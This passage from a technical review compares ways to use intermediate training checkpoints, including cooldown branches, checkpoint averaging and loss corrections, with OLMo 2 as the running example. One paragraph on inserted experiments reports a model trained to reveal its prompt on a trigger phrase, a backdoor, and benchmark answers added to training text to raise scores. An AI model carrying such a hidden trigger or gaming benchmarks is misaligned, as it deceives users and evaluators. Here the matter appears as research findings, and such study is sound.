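If decay harms fine-tuning by increasing the curvature of the loss around the weights, training that limits curvature should reduce the harm. Watts and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the catastrophic overtraining paper, tested this with SAM, an optimizer that favours flatter regions of the loss. They use the same curvature approximation for fine-tuning as for rounding the weights. Under this approximation, a model can forget less either because fine-tuning moves its weights less or because the loss is flatter in the direction they move.

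One study compared sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) with the usual optimizer in 60M-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens. After both models had learned new code equally well, the loss on general text had risen by 0.5 with the usual optimizer and by 0.1 with SAM. The gap was smaller after shorter pretraining. SAM models forgot less than ordinary models with the same pretraining loss, so SAM was not simply acting like a shorter run. The study attributes the improvement to the lower curvature it found in the direction of fine-tuning with SAM, rather than to smaller changes in the weights.

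The approximation is less reliable for large changes. Springer and colleagues found that it greatly underestimates the damage in 30M models, while Watts and colleagues found that it usually overestimates the damage in 60M models. The settings differ, but curvature near the starting point evidently does not fully explain the damage.

The benefit also appeared in the OLMo 2 1B that Watts and colleagues mid-trained with SAM. It lost 31% less of its general performance than the ordinary version after fine-tuning on one maths dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions. For a fourth dataset, about music, the paper reports an improvement in one place and none in another. SAM roughly doubles the compute needed for each training step, but mid-training covers only about 1% of this model's tokens, so it adds little to the total.

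## Which intermediate checkpoints can stand in for a finished model

Many of the disagreements in the earlier sections arose because researchers compared checkpoints at different points in a learning rate schedule. A checkpoint from the middle of a cosine run differs from the model a shorter run would have produced. After 2 trillion tokens, OLMo 2 7B's learning rate is still 69% of its peak. A run planned for 2 trillion tokens would have lowered the rate faster and ended at 10% of the peak.

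In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than training data as computing budgets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues argued in 2022 that the OpenAI team reached this conclusion partly because it had used losses from the middle of learning-rate schedules meant for longer runs. Those losses were higher than shorter, finished runs would have reached, so training on less data looked less effective than it was.

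The finished OLMo 2 models are awkward to compare with checkpoints for another reason. The released 7B is an average of three mid-training runs:

$$\theta_{\text{released}}=\theta_0+\frac{\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\Delta_3}{3}$$

Here *θ*<sub>0</sub> is the last pretraining checkpoint and each Δ is the total change that one run made to the weights. Where the runs moved in different directions, the average cancels part of the movement, so none of the three runs passed through the released weights. The 13B and 32B averages combine runs of different lengths, so they don't correspond to a single token count. Except for the 1B, whose released weights lie on a single path, a training curve for these models should end at the last checkpoint of one mid-training run, with the released model as a separate point.

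### Separate runs and cooldown branches

The most direct substitute for a mid-run checkpoint is a separate model for each training length, trained with its own complete schedule. This produces real finished models, but runs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 trillion tokens require training on 10 trillion tokens in total. Longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, which is the same problem as in Kumar's quantization experiments.

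Cooldown branches let one long run supply finished models for many training lengths, which avoids most of the compute needed to train each model separately. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues proposed them for this purpose in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024). They trained models at a constant learning rate, annealed short branches from different points, and found that the results scaled about as predictably as those of complete cosine runs.

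Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, used this method on a much larger scale. LLM-jp-4 is a family of open Japanese models, and its 8B version trained at a constant learning rate for most of its first 6.3 trillion tokens. Three branches ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and in each the learning rate fell to zero over 100,000 steps, or about 210 billion tokens. Separate runs of these lengths would take 12.6 trillion tokens in total, while one constant-rate run with three branches takes about 6.7 trillion. Test scores rose quickly in every branch once the decay began.

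A branch does not exactly reproduce a cosine run. In preliminary experiments of up to about 2 trillion tokens, Liu and colleagues found that a constant learning rate followed by a long decay gave a lower loss and better test scores than a cosine schedule. Results improved with longer decays across the whole range they tried, so they depend on the length of the branch.

Researchers have to choose between decay branches of equal length and branches whose length is proportional to the run's. The LLM-jp-4 decays make up 10%, 5% and 3% of their runs. Equal lengths are better for measuring the effect of more data, because every model spends the same number of steps at low learning rates, but proportional lengths are closer to how a developer normally finishes a run.

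Annealing can also bring out skills that don't show in a raw checkpoint's scores. The LLM-jp-4 team switched to a pretraining mix with more maths and code at 6.3 trillion tokens, but did not start decaying the learning rate until after about 10 trillion. GSM8K scores rose gradually before the decay and sharply during it, though the mix did not change when the decay began. Annealing OLMo 2 7B on its original pretraining mix did not raise its GSM8K score. One likely reason is that this mix contains very little maths. If so, annealing helps most with skills the model is already learning from its current data, and a raw checkpoint could make a useful data mix look worse than it is.

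Walsh and colleagues report that in earlier OLMo models, they could replace the last part of the cosine decay with a linear decay to zero and lose little performance, which supports annealing a late checkpoint from a cosine run. But a series of branches from such a run would differ in starting learning rate as well as in amount of data. Branches from OLMo 2 7B at 1 and 4 trillion tokens, for example, would start at 91% and 19% of the peak rate. Models with a long period of constant learning rate, such as SmolLM3, are better starting points for a series.

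### Averaging instead of annealing

Checkpoint averaging can imitate a cooldown without any further training. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show why. Take checkpoints *θ*<sub>0</sub> to *θ<sub>k</sub>* from one run, and let *g<sub>i</sub>* be the change subtracted from the weights between checkpoints *i* − 1 and *i*. A weighted average of the checkpoints is then

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}c_j\theta_j=\theta_0-\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,g_i,\qquad w_i=\sum_{j=i}^{k}c_j$$

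where the weights *c<sub>j</sub>* add up to 1. For a plain average of four checkpoints, every *c<sub>j</sub>* is ¼, so the three changes count for 75%, 50% and 25% of their original size. This resembles a learning rate that falls in three steps. With other values of *c<sub>j</sub>*, the same formula can imitate other decay shapes.

The match is only approximate. A real decay changes the path of the weights, which changes the later updates. The derivation ignores this effect and the optimizer's memory of earlier gradients.

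Tian and colleagues tested checkpoint averaging on a mixture-of-experts model with 16.3 billion parameters, of which it uses 1.4 billion for each token. They trained it at a constant learning rate for 10 trillion tokens. At 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion, they compared an average of four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion tokens with a model annealed by decaying the learning rate over 100 billion tokens. The averaged and annealed models had similar benchmark scores at all five points. A 2025 ByteDance study, which Tian and colleagues discuss, also concluded that averaging can match annealing.

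In a further test, models were trained on selected data for 400 billion tokens, with either a decaying learning rate or a constant one followed by checkpoint averaging. The best averaged model scored 63.95 across all benchmarks, and the best annealed model scored 62.67. After the same fine-tuning, they scored 64.07 and 62.90. This supports averaging as a way to build models, but as an estimate of the annealed model's score, the averaged model's score was more than a point too high.

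A few checkpoints are enough for averaging. Within a window of 80 billion tokens, a single checkpoint scored 60.3, while averages of two, four, eight and sixteen checkpoints scored 62.8, 63.4, 63.8 and 63.6. The amount of training the window covered mattered more than the number of checkpoints in it. OLMo 2 and SmolLM3 have enough public checkpoints to do this, and it requires only storage and testing.

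### Where averages and annealed models differ

Averaged and annealed models differ most clearly in their loss. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, the loss was 0.697 for the averaged model and 0.675 for the annealed one, even though the averaged model did better on benchmarks. They take this as a sign that the averaged model generalises better, but they don't test that explanation. Whether or not it is right, an averaged model is a poor stand-in for an annealed one in studies of the loss itself.

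The two models also differed internally. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The averaged model distributed tokens more evenly among its experts. In a typical layer, its busiest expert was 55% above the mean load, compared with 60% in the annealed model, and its least-used expert was 20% below, compared with 32%. A study of internal structure could therefore reach different conclusions from the two models, even if their benchmark scores agree.

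Checkpoint averages are also misleading for research on fragility. Wang and colleagues found that, at 1.3B parameters, averages from a run with a constant learning rate withstand rounding better than annealed models do, so a study that used them would underestimate the damage rounding does to a normally finished model.

An average over 100 billion tokens also blurs changes that happen over fewer tokens. For example, it would partly smooth out the brief swings in OLMo 3 32B, which is useful for estimating a typical score but not for studying the swings.

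Averaging checkpoints from a single run adds nothing if the learning rate has already fallen. Tian and colleagues averaged checkpoints from within a decay and found no improvement over the annealed model. Annealing an averaged model gave no lasting benefit either. Ai2's averages of OLMo 2 did improve most scores, but Ai2 combined the final checkpoints of separate runs with different data orders, which can differ even after annealing. Those gains are therefore not evidence that averaging within one run helps.

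The derivation suggests a further limit on averaging OLMo 2's pretraining checkpoints. Averaging reduces the weight of the latest updates, but the cosine schedule has already made those updates smaller than earlier ones, so the average approximates a second decay on top of the first. Tian and colleagues found that averages closely matched annealed models in a run with a constant learning rate, and this may not hold for OLMo 2.

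### Correcting the loss by a constant

If annealing always lowered the loss by the same percentage, researchers would not need to anneal anything. They could measure a checkpoint's loss and apply a correction:

$$L_{\text{annealed}}\approx(1-k)\,L_{\text{raw}}$$

von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, found such a constant. Diffusion language models learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. Annealing over the last 20% of training improved their loss by 2.45%, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.138 percentage points. A loss of 3.00 would become about 2.93.

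The main tests used models with 25 and 85 million parameters. Annealing left the best batch size and learning rate almost unchanged, and the corrected curve kept its shape throughout a run. The same percentage correction also fitted models with 3 and 10 billion parameters, although von Rütte and colleagues had to extrapolate what the loss of these larger models would have been without annealing. The correction let them estimate results for every training length from a single run at each setting, which made a search over 510 runs feasible.

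A constant percentage cannot change which model size is best for a given amount of computation. Researchers usually describe the best size *N*\* as a power of the computation *C*:

$$N^*(C)\propto C^{a}$$

If every loss falls by 2.45%, the lowest loss is still the lowest, and the exponent *a* stays the same. The exponent can change only if annealing reduces loss by a larger percentage at some model sizes than at others.

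This seems to have happened in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Their models include a layer that expresses predictions partly through about 34,000 named concepts, such as academic publishing. The team tried the constant correction, got inconsistent results across model types and sizes, and annealed every checkpoint instead. According to the paper's text, annealing raised *a* from 0.574 to 0.686 for diffusion models with the concept layer. With ten times the computation, the best model would then be 4.9 times as large rather than 3.7 times. However, the paper's table of exponents appears to give 0.503 for the annealed models, which would be a fall, so the size and even the direction of the change are uncertain.

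Annealing also reduced the independence loss by a factor of 3 to 10 and made its trend with computation much clearer. This loss measures how much the named concepts overlap with the unnamed ones that the model learns for itself. The other three measures of interpretability changed little.

Two other changes during annealing weaken these results as evidence against a constant correction. Madsen and colleagues stopped supplying the correct named concepts and limited how many concepts the model could use at once, and they attribute the large fall in the independence loss to these changes. The changes could also have affected small models more than large ones, because the concept layer makes up most of the parameters in the smallest. The team also trained ordinary next-token models without a concept layer, which would give a cleaner test, but the detailed before-and-after comparison covers only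 diffusion models with a concept layer.

Ai2's learning rate experiments for OLMo 2 already provide evidence against using one constant correction everywhere, because annealing removed gaps in loss that such a correction would have kept. A constant correction would also over-correct late checkpoints from a cosine run, whose loss already includes part of the benefit of annealing. The correction is most plausible for checkpoints that share one recipe and a constant learning rate, after a few real cooldowns have confirmed the percentage.

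### Rankings and scaling laws from unfinished runs

Often the aim is only to learn which of two training recipes is better, and a small model can help with this even if its scores don't match the finished model's. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of comparisons. One in five decisions would still have been wrong, and close comparisons matter most to a developer refining a good recipe.

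Whether unfinished runs rank the same way as finished ones depends on what is being compared. Von Rütte and colleagues found the same best settings with and without annealing. In Ai2's experiments, the lowest peak learning rate ranked first before annealing but last, by a small margin, after it. LLM-jp-4's GSM8K score rose during its learning-rate decay, which suggests that annealing favours some data mixes over others. It is safer to anneal each candidate briefly before comparing them, as Ai2 did when it chose OLMo 2's mid-training data.

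To choose between data changes, Liu and colleagues took an intermediate checkpoint of the 8B model at 3.8 trillion tokens and trained eight versions of it for another 210 billion tokens each. Each version combined some of five proposed changes, so that eight runs could estimate all five effects. Adding web maths was the only change with a clear benefit, and only on one of two test suites (*p* = 0.025). With ten effects tested, one result that strong could easily be due to chance. The design also cannot separate the effect of one change from the interaction between two others. The team adopted the maths data and the finished model did well, but they did not train a finished model without that data, so we cannot tell whether the choice was right.

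Intermediate checkpoints can also help predict how larger models will perform. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected losses from 485 published models and found that including intermediate checkpoints made scaling laws substantially more accurate than using final losses alone. The extra points from each run reduce the influence of chance, which helps when a researcher has only a few runs. Hoffmann's criticism still applies when the question is how long a model should train, because each point then has to represent a finished run of that length, which can bias the answer. A formula that includes the learning rate, such as Tissue's or Luo's, can use the extra points while reducing that bias.

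### Inserting experiments into a newer recipe

Some Pythia findings concern the effect of particular training text, such as how many times a passage must appear in the training data before a model can reproduce it. Adding such text to a training run that uses a newer recipe is a more direct test of whether these findings still hold than testing existing checkpoints.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once while retraining OLMo 2 1B from scratch on 210 billion tokens. They used Ai2's data order and learning rate schedule for the first 90,000 steps, then lowered the learning rate to zero over 10,000 more. The experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the total. The original OLMo 2 1B serves as the control during the first 90,000 steps.

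Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the main results. In one, the team added benchmark questions with their answers to the training text. Four repetitions raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19 points. In another, the model completed 74.4% of a set of passages word for word, although none of those exact passages appeared in full in its training text. In a third, the model learned to reveal its prompt when given a trigger phrase. Training on these kinds of text therefore has similar effects under the OLMo 2 recipe to those in the earlier studies, at least for a training run of this length.

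The experiments could have interfered with each other, so Bordt and Pawelczyk devised a test for it. They briefly trained an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, taken at 210 billion tokens, with text from one experiment at a time making up about 1% of each batch. After each run they measured the outcomes of all the experiments, and they found no significant effects of one experiment on another. To check the method, they also applied it to ordinary benchmarks and found clear interference. For example, training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

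The test would miss interactions that build up slowly, and it was not suitable for the experiment on reciting unseen passages. Still, the experiments barely affected the model overall. It scored 55.15% on 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions, compared with 55.51% for the original.

The run's main limitation is its length of 210 billion tokens, which is shorter than Pythia's. It also has no mid-training. Researchers can use it to test whether findings hold with a different architecture, dataset and tokenizer, but not whether they hold after trillions of tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for inserting text into training resumed from existing OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 checkpoints. A researcher could add the same text at 300 billion and at 3 trillion tokens, then anneal both branches and compare them.

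### Matching the checkpoint to the question

| Research question | Suitable checkpoint | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| When does a skill or internal structure first appear? | Raw checkpoints from one run | Wide gaps early on, and brief swings later |
| How good would a shorter finished run have been? | A cooldown branch on unchanged data | Scores depend on the length of the decay |
| What does more data do, apart from the learning rate? | Equal cooldowns from several points in a constant-rate run | A single branch cannot answer this |
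| What would the benchmark scores be after annealing? | An average of about four constant-rate checkpoints | Unsuitable for loss, rounding or fast changes |
| Which model size or training length is best? | Finished runs or cooldown branches | Constant corrections may favour some sizes |
| What does the mid-training data add? | Two anneals from one checkpoint, on old and new data | Raw checkpoints mix annealing with new data |
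| How fragile is a model to rounding or fine-tuning? | A model annealed exactly as in the recipe of interest | Averages and raw checkpoints look too robust |
| Does certain text have the same effect in a newer recipe? | A new run or branch with the text inserted | Interference between experiments |
| How does the released model behave? | The released weights | An average may lie on no training path |

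### An example with OLMo 2 7B

Suppose a researcher has measured how much training text the finished Pythia-6.9B can recite and wants to know whether much longer training changes the result. The released OLMo 2 7B is a poor comparison because it was also trained on new data and its weights were averaged. Its last pretraining checkpoint comes before both changes, but the learning rate at that point had only fallen to 19% of its peak.

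A better choice is to anneal that checkpoint for 50 billion tokens on the original pretraining mix, as Walsh and colleagues did when they tested their mid-training data. This takes about 11,900 steps and, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, about 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or roughly 1,500 hours on one Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. Pythia's learning rate stopped at a tenth of its peak, so the researcher should also save a checkpoint about halfway through, when OLMo 2's rate falls to a tenth of its own peak.

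This model still differs from Pythia in architecture, tokenizer and data. To separate the effects of those differences from the effect of longer training, the researcher can anneal a second branch from the OLMo 2 checkpoint nearest to 300 billion tokens. Comparing this branch with Pythia-6.9B shows the combined effect of the other recipe changes at a similar amount of training. Comparing the two OLMo 2 branches shows the effect of another 3.6 trillion tokens. Each model's test passages should come from its own training text, and they should be similar across models in how often they were repeated and how far from the end of training they appeared.

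Two public models then make it possible to measure the effects of Ai2's final steps. Comparing the late branch with the last checkpoint of one mid-training run mainly shows the effect of the different data, and comparing that checkpoint with the released model shows the effect of averaging. Only the two branches need new training.

The early branch starts its anneal at 99% of the peak learning rate and the late one at 19%, so 50 billion tokens may not anneal both equally well. In Ai2's experiments at 300 billion tokens, doubling the anneal to 100 billion raised average scores by 0.4 to 0.7 points, though part of that gain could come from the extra text. The researcher can also extend the early branch's anneal to 100 billion tokens. If the amount of recited text changes noticeably, the extra pretraining alone does not explain the difference between the two branches.
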